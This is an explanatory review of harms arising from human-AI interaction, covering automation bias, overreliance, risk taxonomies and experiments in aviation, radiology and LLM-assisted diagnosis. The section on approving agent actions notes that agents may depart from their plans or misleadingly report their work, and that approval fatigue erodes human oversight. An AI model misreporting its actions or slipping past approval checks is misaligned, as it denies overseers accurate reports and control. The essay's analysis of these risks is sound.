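# Harms that arise between AI systems and the people who use them, and how to test for them

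## What interaction harms are and where risk classifications put them

Some harms from artificial intelligence arise only when a person and a system interact. In a familiar example, a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, the chatbot cites judgments that don't exist, and the lawyer finds them plausible and puts them in a brief without checking. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) quotes an expert who calls such briefs "poster child" examples of people relying too much on AI and estimates that a single one could easily cost $10,000. Lawyers in such cases usually know how to look up a judgment, and a model that occasionally invents a citation does little damage to someone who looks up every one.

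An *interaction harm* is a harm whose likelihood depends on how a system and its users act on each other, and which tests of either alone do not reveal. For example, asking a chatbot legal questions would show testers how often it invents citations, but not how many of those citations end up in court. That also depends on how convincing the answers look to lawyers and how much time lawyers have to check them.

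A hospital pharmacist who checks prescriptions with an AI system that flags suspect doses can make two kinds of error. If the system flags a safe dose and she changes it, she makes a *commission error*, which means acting on wrong automated advice. If the system does not flag a dangerous dose and she therefore approves it, she makes an *omission error*, which means missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. Both may result from *automation bias*, the tendency to give automated output too much weight and to discount or not look for contrary evidence.

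*Overreliance* is a wider term for accepting a system's output, or depending on the system, when one's own judgement or another source would have served better. It covers the pharmacist's errors as well as a lonely person turning to a chatbot when a friend or a doctor would do more good. Distrusting every output doesn't solve the problem, because a pharmacist who overrides every flag rejects good advice along with bad. *Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so measuring it requires counting both.

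Other harms take time to develop. After two years with the system, the pharmacist may have lost her ability to spot a bad dose. This is *deskilling*, the loss of an existing ability because a system now does the work that kept it in practice. To find out, the hospital would have to measure her *unassisted performance*, which is how well she does the task without the AI system. A *feedback loop* is a process in which a system's outputs change people or data, and that change becomes part of the system's next input. If the hospital trains the next version of the system on the doses she approved, her omission errors go into the training data as correct answers.

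A *static evaluation* scores a model's responses to fixed inputs, such as 1,000 prescriptions with known answers, with no user who adapts to those responses. An *interaction-level test* measures the person and the system together, over one or more sessions. In such a test, researchers may use a *seeded error*, a mistake they deliberately place in the system's output to see whether users catch it. They may also replace the person with a *simulated user*, a language model instructed to play a person talking to the system under test.

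### Sound parts, unsafe whole

The idea that sound parts can combine into an unsafe whole is older than today's AI and belongs to system safety engineering, which aviation and other industries use to prevent accidents. In *Safety-III*, a paper on health care, MIT aeronautics professor Nancy Leveson defines safety as freedom from losses that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable, and a hazard as a state of the system that can lead to such a loss. Safety in this sense is an emergent property, which means it arises from how the parts interact and fit together, so nobody can find it by inspecting them one at a time. Leveson writes that two people may each behave in a way that looks safe in isolation but be unsafe together.

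Leveson's example is a hospital laboratory. Poor analysis of a specimen can harm a patient, and a hospital can address that by improving the analysis. But the adverse events she calls the most difficult to prevent come from flawed communication between the laboratory and the physician, perhaps through an electronic health record. A correct result does not help the patient if it is presented in a way that leads a competent physician to misread it. The hospital therefore has to control how results are communicated as well as how they are produced.

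People naturally test a system part by part, and this approach has a good record in the natural sciences. Leveson lists the assumptions it needs: findings about the parts can be combined into a finding about the whole, separating the parts does not distort the property of interest, and the interactions among the parts are fully known and fairly simple. Anyone who infers from a high benchmark score and a qualified pharmacist that the two will be safe together makes all three assumptions. The second looks the weakest, because a person may well check differently when she has a checking system beside her. Leveson wants to add to the study of parts, not abandon it.

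She also insists on separating reliability from safety. A gun can work just as reliably in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert, but firing it is safe only in the desert, with the gun pointed away from the shooter. The distinction matters for AI systems because most published scores measure something close to reliability: how often a model gives the right answer to a fixed question.

High reliability can even add to the danger. Leveson holds that most major accidents happen while a system is operating with high reliability, and that a long run without losses makes people overconfident, which changes their behaviour and raises the risk. An expert quoted by Saeri and colleagues similarly says that because generative AI is nearly accurate, people lose their suspicion over time and come to trust it for everything, though its errors can be very large. Both claims rest on experience, not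 measurement. If they are right, making a model more accurate improves safety less than the gain in accuracy would imply, because people also check its output less.

Social scientists take a similar view, which they call "sociotechnical". The research institute Data & Society holds that a technology's safety in the real world always depends on both its technical design and wider social forces, including bureaucracy, human labour and power, and that explaining outcomes means looking at the "middle ground" between the two. Interaction harm is a narrower idea, focused on the exchanges between a system and the people who use it, which a researcher can vary and measure. Weidinger and colleagues give these exchanges their own layer in a three-layer framework for evaluating AI.

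### A test for the category

A definition that speaks of likelihood "depending on" two things at once needs a way to check whether it applies. Statistics has one. Let H(m,u) be the harm rate, the share of cases that end in harm, when people in condition u use model m. Take two models, m0 and m1, and two user conditions, u0 and u1. The interaction is

[H(m1,u1) − H(m1,u0)] − [H(m0,u1) − H(m0,u0)]

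The left-hand bracket is the extra harm from moving users of model m1 from condition u0 to condition u1. The right-hand bracket is the same quantity for users of model m0. If the change of condition adds the same amount of harm whichever model people use, the difference is zero.

A hypothetical example shows how separate tests can miss a harm. Model m0 makes obvious errors, such as a dose a thousand times too large. Model m1 makes fluent errors, such as a wrong but believable dose with a believable reason. Users are unhurried in condition u0 and hurried in condition u1. Suppose each model errs in 10% of its answers and harm follows whenever the user misses the error, so the harm rate is the error rate times the share of errors that users miss.

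| Combination | Model errs in | Users miss | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| m0 (obvious errors), u0 (unhurried) | 10% of answers | 10% of errors | 1% |
| m0 (obvious errors), u1 (hurried) | 10% of answers | 10% of errors | 1% |
| m1 (fluent errors), u0 (unhurried) | 10% of answers | 10% of errors | 1% |
| m1 (fluent errors), u1 (hurried) | 10% of answers | 60% of errors | 6% |

Only hurried users of the fluent model let most errors through, because users notice an absurd dose even when hurried and look up a believable one when they have time. The interaction is (6 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 5 percentage points.

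A static evaluation finds the two models equally good, since both err in 10% of answers. A study of the old model, m0, finds that hurry does no harm, and a trial of the new model, m1, with unhurried volunteers finds nothing wrong either. Adding up these results gives a predicted harm rate of 1% for hurried users of m1, but the true rate is 6%. The interaction is the gap between the true rate and the sum of the separate effects, which here is five percentage points.

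A better benchmark score may not close the gap. If m1 improves until it errs in only 5% of answers, and users miss the same shares of errors as before, unhurried users suffer harm in 0.5% of cases and hurried users in 3%. For hurried users, m1 is still three times as harmful as m0, even though it scores twice as well on the benchmark.

The formula's result depends on the scale and the baseline. If a change of condition raises the harm rate from 1% to 2% for m0 and from 3% to 6% for m1, the increases are one and three percentage points, which gives an interaction of two points. But the rate doubles in both cases, so an analyst who uses ratios will report no interaction. Percentage points are the better choice when the aim is to count people harmed. The baseline m0 may be an older model, a rival product or no AI at all, and the result means something different for each.

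Interactions also take many cases to detect, because the estimate combines the uncertainty of all four rates. With 100 independent cases in each of the four combinations above, the standard error of the interaction is about 2.9 points, too large to reliably distinguish a 5-point effect from chance. With 500 cases in each, it falls to about 1.3 points. A small trial that finds no interaction is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

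Besides hurry, the user condition can be inexperience or a year of daily use. With a year of daily use, the formula covers deskilling, where u0 is the first week and u1 is the fiftieth. The formula fits feedback loops less well because the users' behaviour changes the model itself. Since m1 in December then differs from m1 in January, repeated measurement has to replace the single table of four fixed combinations.

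### Where the classifications file these harms

Lists of AI risks guide what developers test and what regulators ask about, so it matters whether they include interaction harms. The best-known official survey is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and more than 100 experts helped produce. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are divided into reliability challenges and loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on labour markets and risks to human autonomy, including automation bias.

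This classification splits a single event between two categories. When the pharmacist accepts a wrong dose, the wrong output is a reliability challenge, which counts as a malfunction, while her readiness to accept it is automation bias, which counts as a systemic risk. Readers will look for a remedy in the model or in society, depending on whether they work on malfunctions or systemic risks. "Systemic" also suggests slow, large-scale change, but automation bias can injure a single patient in an afternoon. The category is still defensible, because a small bias in judgement becomes a societal problem when it is repeated across millions of users. Bengio and colleagues also cover only risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities, so they don't claim to classify every risk.

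Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) aim more for completeness in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database of 1,725 risks that they extracted from 74 existing frameworks. They sort the entries once by effect and once by cause.

The sorting by effect has seven domains with 24 subdomains. One domain, human-computer interaction, contains the subdomains "overreliance and unsafe use" and "loss of human agency and autonomy". The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, a guide to the database, sums up this domain as problematic relationships between humans and AI systems. Overreliance and unsafe use includes emotional dependence, treating a system as if it were a person, the exploitation of users' trust by malicious actors, and the unsuitable use of AI in a medical emergency. Loss of agency means that people delegate key decisions to AI, or that AI systems make decisions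 that diminish human control, until people feel disempowered or become "cognitively enfeebled".

Someone who looks for interaction harms only in the database's domain with "interaction" in its name will miss many of them. The subdomain for false or misleading information, in the misinformation domain, covers inaccurate beliefs in users and the harm that follows when people make decisions based on them. The lawyer's and the pharmacist's cases belong there. Another subdomain, on lack of transparency, includes people's inability to identify and correct a system's errors.

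Sorting risks by cause is more revealing, because calling a harm an interaction harm is a claim about its cause. For each risk, Slattery and colleagues record who or what causes it, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether this happens before or after deployment. They assign each risk only one "entity", which can be "human", "AI" or "other". "Other" includes risks that arise from human-AI interaction rather than from either agent alone, but also every risk whose source the original framework left ambiguous or unspecified. It accounts for 21% of the coded risks, or about 310 of the 1,480 that had enough detail to be coded by cause.

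The true share of interaction harms could be higher or lower than 21%. Some of the 310 risks are only vaguely described and aren't interaction harms, which inflates the figure. But the rule of one entity per risk can also lower it. When a framework describes overreliance as something users do, a coder may reasonably choose "human", which leaves that risk out of the 310.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme simplifies, since many risks emerge from human decisions and AI behaviour acting together, and that existing taxonomies "rarely theorised these interaction effects explicitly". They add that most taxonomies describe risks without trying to explain them. A database built from such material can record that people worry about overreliance, but it contains little about how a competent person comes to accept a wrong answer, which test designers need to know.

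### How experts rate them

Saeri and colleagues, from the same research group, then ran a Delphi study to assess how serious each of the 24 risks is. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings with reasons over several rounds, and can revise their ratings after reading what the others wrote. Between September and November 2025, the researchers surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the next five years. They published the results in June 2026.

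Overreliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks by expected severity, but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. The two rankings draw on different groups of experts, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field (111 counted overreliance as theirs) but could choose their top concerns from the whole list. To explain the gap, Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may overestimate risks outside their own field, or that they may have had worries the severity scale does not fully capture.

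The second explanation has some merit. The scale's ten areas of harm include deaths and injuries, financial loss, damage to property, civil rights and privacy, but not lost skill or weakened judgement. An expert who fears that doctors will forget how to diagnose can record that fear only as a effect on one of the listed areas, such as deaths or financial loss. One participant described overreliance as an erosion of judgement that "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing" and is very hard to reverse once institutions have absorbed it. A scale that measures damage within five years is poorly suited to a harm that develops this way. Health care is the exception, because the harm there is easy to express in the scale's terms, and the panel rated that sector highly vulnerable to overreliance, with a median of 4 out of 5.

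More of the panel, 127 of 272, called themselves specialists in loss of agency. For all 24 risks, including these two, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 5% even if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. One participant gave loss of agency a 10% chance of catastrophe without new precautions and 5% with them, reasoning that cheap measures rarely affect a gradual loss of control. Another expected people to neglect the risk over the next five years, although that may be when they can still do something about it.

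Saeri and colleagues present these numbers as summaries of belief, not as frequencies. The experts were also partly self-selected, which may over-represent people who are worried. The ratings are decent evidence that specialists take interaction harms seriously, but not of how often such harms occur.

### Three objections

Even if every harm needs a context, not every AI harm is an interaction harm. Leveson's gun is dangerous only where there are people, but a harm can depend on context without any interaction between the context and the model. Suppose that hurry adds two percentage points of harm whichever model people use, so that the rate rises from 1% to 3% with m0 and from 2% to 4% with m1. Context matters here, but the interaction is (4 − 2) − (3 − 1) = 0, and the hospital could have learned all it needed by testing the model and hurry separately. A model that recommends a lethal dose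 to everybody also falls outside the category, because a static evaluation will catch it. Exact zeros are rare in real data, however, so anyone who uses the category has to say how large an interaction must be before it counts.

A model can affect how much harm users suffer even when the users are equally careless. In the worked example, the hurried users of m0 and m1 are the same kind of people under the same pressure, yet one group suffers six times the harm of the other. Practical people are more likely to object that these harms are user errors. They are right that the lawyer had a duty to check the citations, and a court may well penalise him for not doing so, but deciding who is to blame is different from predicting harm. Leveson argues that people act on beliefs about their situation, and that a system's design can make a wrong belief hard to notice or even reward unsafe behaviour.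 When many people fail to follow a procedure, she takes this as a sign that its designers assumed the wrong things about how people behave. Experts on the Delphi panel disagreed about who is responsible for loss of agency. One held users primarily responsible and put his or her hopes in AI literacy, while another held developers primarily responsible because they set the objectives and constraints within which users act. Some harms are due to the user alone. A person who would have signed an unread document from any source does equal damage with every model, so the formula gives zero.

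Changing a system's design is often the best remedy for an interaction harm, but finding the defect requires studying how people use the system. Leveson gives the example of hospital tubing that delivers medication, oxygen and nutrition. Universal connectors make it possible to join the wrong tubes, so a patient can be harmed even when each tube works and the nurse is competent. The best remedy is to give the different types of tube connectors that do not fit one another. Testing the tubes for leaks would not reveal the defect, because the harm arises from how people connect them. Testing a model alone would likewise miss harm that its errors cause only when a reader is in a hurry.

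The developer also doesn't control everything that counts as design. One participant in the Delphi study pointed out that firms that buy or license a model can ignore effective measures against overreliance, and have incentives to do so. A hospital that cuts its pharmacy staff moves its pharmacists from condition u0 to condition u1 without any change to the model.

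## Automation bias: accepting wrong advice and missing what the system misses

Automation bias can grow out of sensible behaviour. Suppose that in her first week with the AI system, the hospital pharmacist spends two minutes recalculating each dose it flags and finds that the system is nearly always right. By the second month she recalculates only the flagged doses that look odd and glances at unflagged prescriptions. One day the system flags a safe dose and gives a believable reason. She lowers the dose, the patient recovers a little more slowly than he should have, and nobody connects the two. She never learns of the error, so it doesn't lead her to start checking again, and she may even remember it as another time the system was right.

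Some reduction in checking is reasonable. A check is worth making if

e × d × L > k

where e is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals the error, L is the loss avoided and k is the cost of the check. If e falls from 5% to 1%, a check is worth a fifth of what it was, and a busy person should make fewer of them. Reliance becomes a bias when people check less than this comparison justifies, or when they follow the system against better evidence in front of them. Showing that people accept wrong advice is therefore not enough to show bias, since anyone who relies on a good but imperfect source will sometimes accept wrong advice.

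### Two kinds of error in a flight simulator

Some of the cleanest evidence of automation bias predates today's AI. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students with the aid knew that it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

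Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (omission errors), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (commission errors), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although a glance at the gauges would have shown that each instruction was wrong.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. By Skitka's averages, they gave about 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events, but about 2.3 fewer on the unannounced events and 3.9 fewer on the events with wrong instructions. The students are better off without the aid if the errors it causes are more than about 1.8 times as serious as the errors it prevents.

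The students believed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive trust doesn't seem to explain why they failed to check the gauges. The result fits a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which attributes such errors mainly to attention. In their account, people with several tasks at once shift attention away from the task that a machine is handling, and scrutinise the machine less as their trust in it grows. If they aren't looking at the gauges, they miss events that the aid doesn't announce. Commission errors can arise in the same way, but Skitka also points to cases where people notice the contrary evidence and discount it.

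Omission errors also appear in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Each reader examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers had apparently come to treat an unmarked area as a sign that there was nothing to find. The study is small and its cases contained far more AI errors than normal work would, but it compares the same readers on the same cases with and without AI, which many studies of automation bias do not.

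### When doctors receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the best-known medical experiment on commission errors. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

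Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was, which in a clinic could lead to needless further tests for a healthy woman.

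These figures overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they compare readings made with good advice to readings made with bad advice. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so nobody knows how they would have done without one. If the very experienced group would have rated 70% of the cases correctly alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 25 percentage points, not 37. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is therefore good evidence that radiologists at every level of experience are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but not of how often such suggestions mislead them at work.

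*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, tested for automation bias in people using large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on these models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted the recommendations.

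The physicians given faulty recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These scores include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole difference came from the three misleading cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. As with the mammograms, the comparison group had good advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap may be help that the misled physicians didn't get.

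Automation bias also seems to occur in the care of real patients, though laboratory studies could exaggerate its effects there. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which a computer misread electrocardiograms as atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the error in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners that they did not need.

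### Losing "I don't know"

A person who doubts an answer can also decline to give one, but most experiments don't offer that option. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments that asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

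In an experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask for the AI's answer declined 3%. Accuracy also fell. In three later experiments, people with no money at stake answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI's advice was nearly always wrong, and the drop means that some people who followed it gave up answers they would have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

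Relying on the AI could have been sensible delegation even though its advice was wrong, contrary to what Marcoccia and colleagues argue. The participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had chosen questions to defeat the model, and a person who has found chatbots reliable about films has fair grounds to rely on one. The flight-simulator students clearly relied on the aid too much, because they had gauges in view that they knew were accurate, while many of the film participants may just have had bad luck. In either case, it matters that people said "I don't know" less often, because a pharmacist who recognises that they don't know would phone the doctor who wrote the prescription. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that it is still untested whether people stop saying it to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

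### Why checks fall away

Checking AI advice takes much more effort in some tasks than in others. Sánchez notes that a doctor can check a highlighted region of an image by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He suggests that this may be why AI support has improved detection in large screening trials while evidence of benefit in open-ended diagnosis is scarce, though no trial has tested the idea. Even when advice is easy to check, people may still follow it when it is wrong. Most of the students in the simulator followed wrong instructions, although they could check an instruction in about a second.

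A language model's fluent wording probably does more to hide errors than to create deference, because it removes the clumsiness that might have made a reader suspicious. Mark Steyvers and his colleagues found that people generally overestimate how accurate these models' answers are, and judge that accuracy better when the wording expresses uncertainty, as UC Irvine (2025) reported. But Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, found that adding a written justification made no significant difference to how much weight 118 students gave the advice. Nor did it matter whether the students thought the advice came from a chatbot or a human expert. The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw only a suggested category, with no persuasive prose, and still followed it.

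There is less direct evidence that time pressure causes automation bias than one might expect. Qazi's physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, longer than many real consultations, and the errors still misled them. Marcoccia and colleagues summarise experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted a faulty AI became less accurate and more confident, and neither time pressure nor incentives removed this pattern. Time pressure very likely makes the bias worse, because each check takes up more of the available time, but the bias can occur without it.

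Holding people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights with automation failures, and told some of them that they would have to answer for their performance. This made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers did not assign that feeling at random, so careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, many also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so interviews alone can mislead accident investigators about what pilots saw.

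Financial incentives had a small effect. In one of the film experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining, with a reminder of these terms on every question. Among those with AI, the payments cut requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised accuracy from 11% to 16%. They still declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people with the same payments and no AI. Based on these averages, access to the AI increased the loss over the six questions from about 3 cents to about 36 cents.

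### Where the effect is weak or absent

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for automation bias in a trial of 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals and did not find it. Their chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then gave the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. If the specialists had copied from the reports, their notes on these patients should have differed from those on patients who never used the chatbot. A statistical classifier could not distinguish the two sets of notes, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

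This is the most realistic of the studies, and it is evidence against the idea that doctors copy whatever a machine shows them. The specialists read each report for about 15 seconds and then talked to the patient, so they had their own evidence to compare with it. But a comparison of all notes may miss copied errors, because if a chatbot is usually right, doctors who copy its few errors will change very few notes. Where the specialists had written notes, these mostly agreed with the chatbot's reports, and outright disagreement was below 6% in each area compared. A trial that deliberately put errors in the reports would be a more sensitive test, but it would be hard to justify with real patients.

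Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, avoided that difficulty by simulating the patients. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations on hard cases. They saw an AI assistant's suggestions in some consultations, while in the others the assistant ran in the background with its suggestions hidden. When the suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if it was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. The difference points towards automation bias, but with so few cases it could be chance (P = 0.09).

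The 38.8% matters more than the difference. Doctors often gave the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant without seeing its advice, presumably because some cases mislead both. Experimenters who only count how often people agree with wrong advice will therefore mistake some errors people would have made alone for automation bias. Across all consultations, the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of cases with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

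People also ignore a lot of good advice. In the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, Joshua Zonca says people tend to stick to their own opinion even when an adviser is more competent, and to prefer confident advisers to reliable ones. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general weakness in how people take advice. If so, the system's design still matters because it determines how often people get advice and how easily they can tell good advice from bad.

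### When a better model lets more errors through

If users check a model's output less carefully as the model improves, more errors can in principle go uncaught than before. Suppose one model is wrong in 5% of cases and its users catch 70% of the errors, so 1.5% of all cases end in an uncaught error. A better model is wrong in 3% of cases, but its users check less carefully and catch only 40% of the errors, so 1.8% of all cases end in an uncaught error. The table shows the same hypothetical models over 10,000 cases, with some variations.

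| Model | Wrong answers | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 500 (5%) | 70% | 150 |
| Better model, equally careful users | 300 (3%) | 70% | 90 |
| Better model, break-even point | 300 (3%) | 50% | 150 |
| Better model, relaxed users | 300 (3%) | 40% | 180 |
| Much better model, no checking at all | 140 (1.4%) | 0% | 140 |

If e is the error rate and c the share of errors that users catch, the rate of uncaught errors is e × (1 − c). The newer model does worse when

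(1 − c₁) / (1 − c₀) > e₀ / e₁

where 0 marks the older model and 1 the newer one. In words, the share of errors that users miss has to grow by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. The error rate here fell by a factor of 1.67, so the missed share had to rise from 30% to more than 50%.

This limits the reversal. Users who miss 30% of errors can at most go on to miss all of them, an increase by a factor of 3.3, so any model that is wrong in less than 1.5% of cases leads to fewer missed errors than the older one, even if nobody checks it. Reversal is a danger mainly when users check carefully at first and the new model is only modestly more accurate. When users already accept nearly everything, a more accurate model has almost no downside.

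Users may catch a smaller share of errors simply because a better model makes fewer obvious ones, leaving a higher proportion of subtle ones. That alone can't cause a reversal. If the old model also made all of the new model's errors, and users are as alert as before, the number that get through can't rise. For the total to rise from 150 to 180, users must let through errors they used to catch, or the new model must make new errors that are hard to spot. The comparison also assumes that the errors are equally harmful and that people use the model equally often. A hospital that uses the better model for twice as many decisions could see more total harm even without a reversal.

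No experiment described so far shows a reversal. The experiments by Skitka, Dratsch, Marcoccia and their colleagues each used an aid with one fixed error rate. A direct test would give two similar groups of users models with different error rates, let them work long enough for habits to form, and count the errors they fail to catch. Reversal is not yet an established effect, but it is a real possibility that developers should check for.

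### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files, running programs or sending messages. Developers often have it ask for the user's permission before certain steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this safeguard is much weaker than it looks. The user has to supervise the agent while doing her own work, and the agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than she can read them. After enough harmless requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue.

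To see why, suppose a coding agent asks a developer for approval 200 times a day, and one request in 1,000 would do damage. She would see a damaging request about once in a five-day week, after hundreds of harmless ones. If reading a request properly takes 30 seconds, she would have to spend 100 minutes a day, or more than eight hours a week, to catch one bad request. Few employers would pay for that, and the developer presumably adopted the agent to save time.

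The judgement is also harder. Someone who approves an agent's action has to foresee what will follow from it, sometimes many steps later, whereas a pharmacist checks whether a dose is right. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers rely on shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. These signals are easy to check but can be wrong, since an agent may depart from its plan or give a misleading account of its work. An agent's actions can also be harder to undo than a diagnosis, which a doctor can often revise, because emails and many payments can't be recalled once sent.

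Both kinds of error also occur when an agent asks a user to approve its steps. Approving a harmful request is a commission error. An omission error occurs when the agent does something harmful without asking, such as deleting a file, and the user misses it because she relies on permission requests to tell her when to look. Asking for more approvals reduces omission errors but increases commission errors. If the agent asked only before steps that are hard or impossible to undo, the user would at least be more likely to read each request properly.

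Mitchell and colleagues propose adding deliberate friction at important steps, providing displays that help users understand again what the agent is doing, and rotating supervisors. Drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation, they also fear that long use erodes the skills people need to supervise. They base their case on older automation research and early reports from users, and none of their proposals has yet been tested in a trial with agents.

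### Do the usual remedies work?

Training is the most popular remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. In a second simulator experiment, Skitka's group gave 144 students one of three kinds of instruction. Students told that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones. Those told that they must verify them followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Students who were taught about automation bias and the errors it causes did clearly better, but still followed 2.59. No form of training reduced omission errors. Every physician in Qazi's first trial had taken the AI training course, so the trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable. It doesn't show that training fails, as is sometimes claimed, because untrained physicians might have done worse.

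Skitka's group also tried adding the word "Verify" to each instruction and giving the pilot a second crew member. Neither had a significant effect on either kind of error. The second crew member had to solve arithmetic problems as well as watch gauges, so the experiment did not test a dedicated checker. It was also too small to rule out modest benefits. Still, an organisation has little reason for confidence if its only safeguards are a warning label and a second signature.

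Explanations sound more promising, because they give users something to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked without AI. The rest saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. The gains from the diagnosis alone (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were too small to distinguish from chance.

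Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their data on wrong advice offer little support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with the plain output. The advice itself was better with step-by-step reasoning, with the model right in 80% of cases compared with 75% without it. One analysis that adjusted for this difference still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but another, limited to cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, found no significant benefit. Radiologists followed wrong advice most often with the list of five, accepting a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, although one might have expected a list of alternatives to guard against premature certainty.

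Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple aids for people who judge a model's answers and know that it is usually but not always right. None of the aids gave an overall advantage. In one of the two studies, though, people who saw arguments for both possible answers judged more accurately when the model was wrong. Since they did no better overall, the arguments probably made them less accurate when the model was right, because a good argument for the wrong answer will persuade some people. Such an aid could still be worthwhile where accepting an error is much worse than rejecting good advice.

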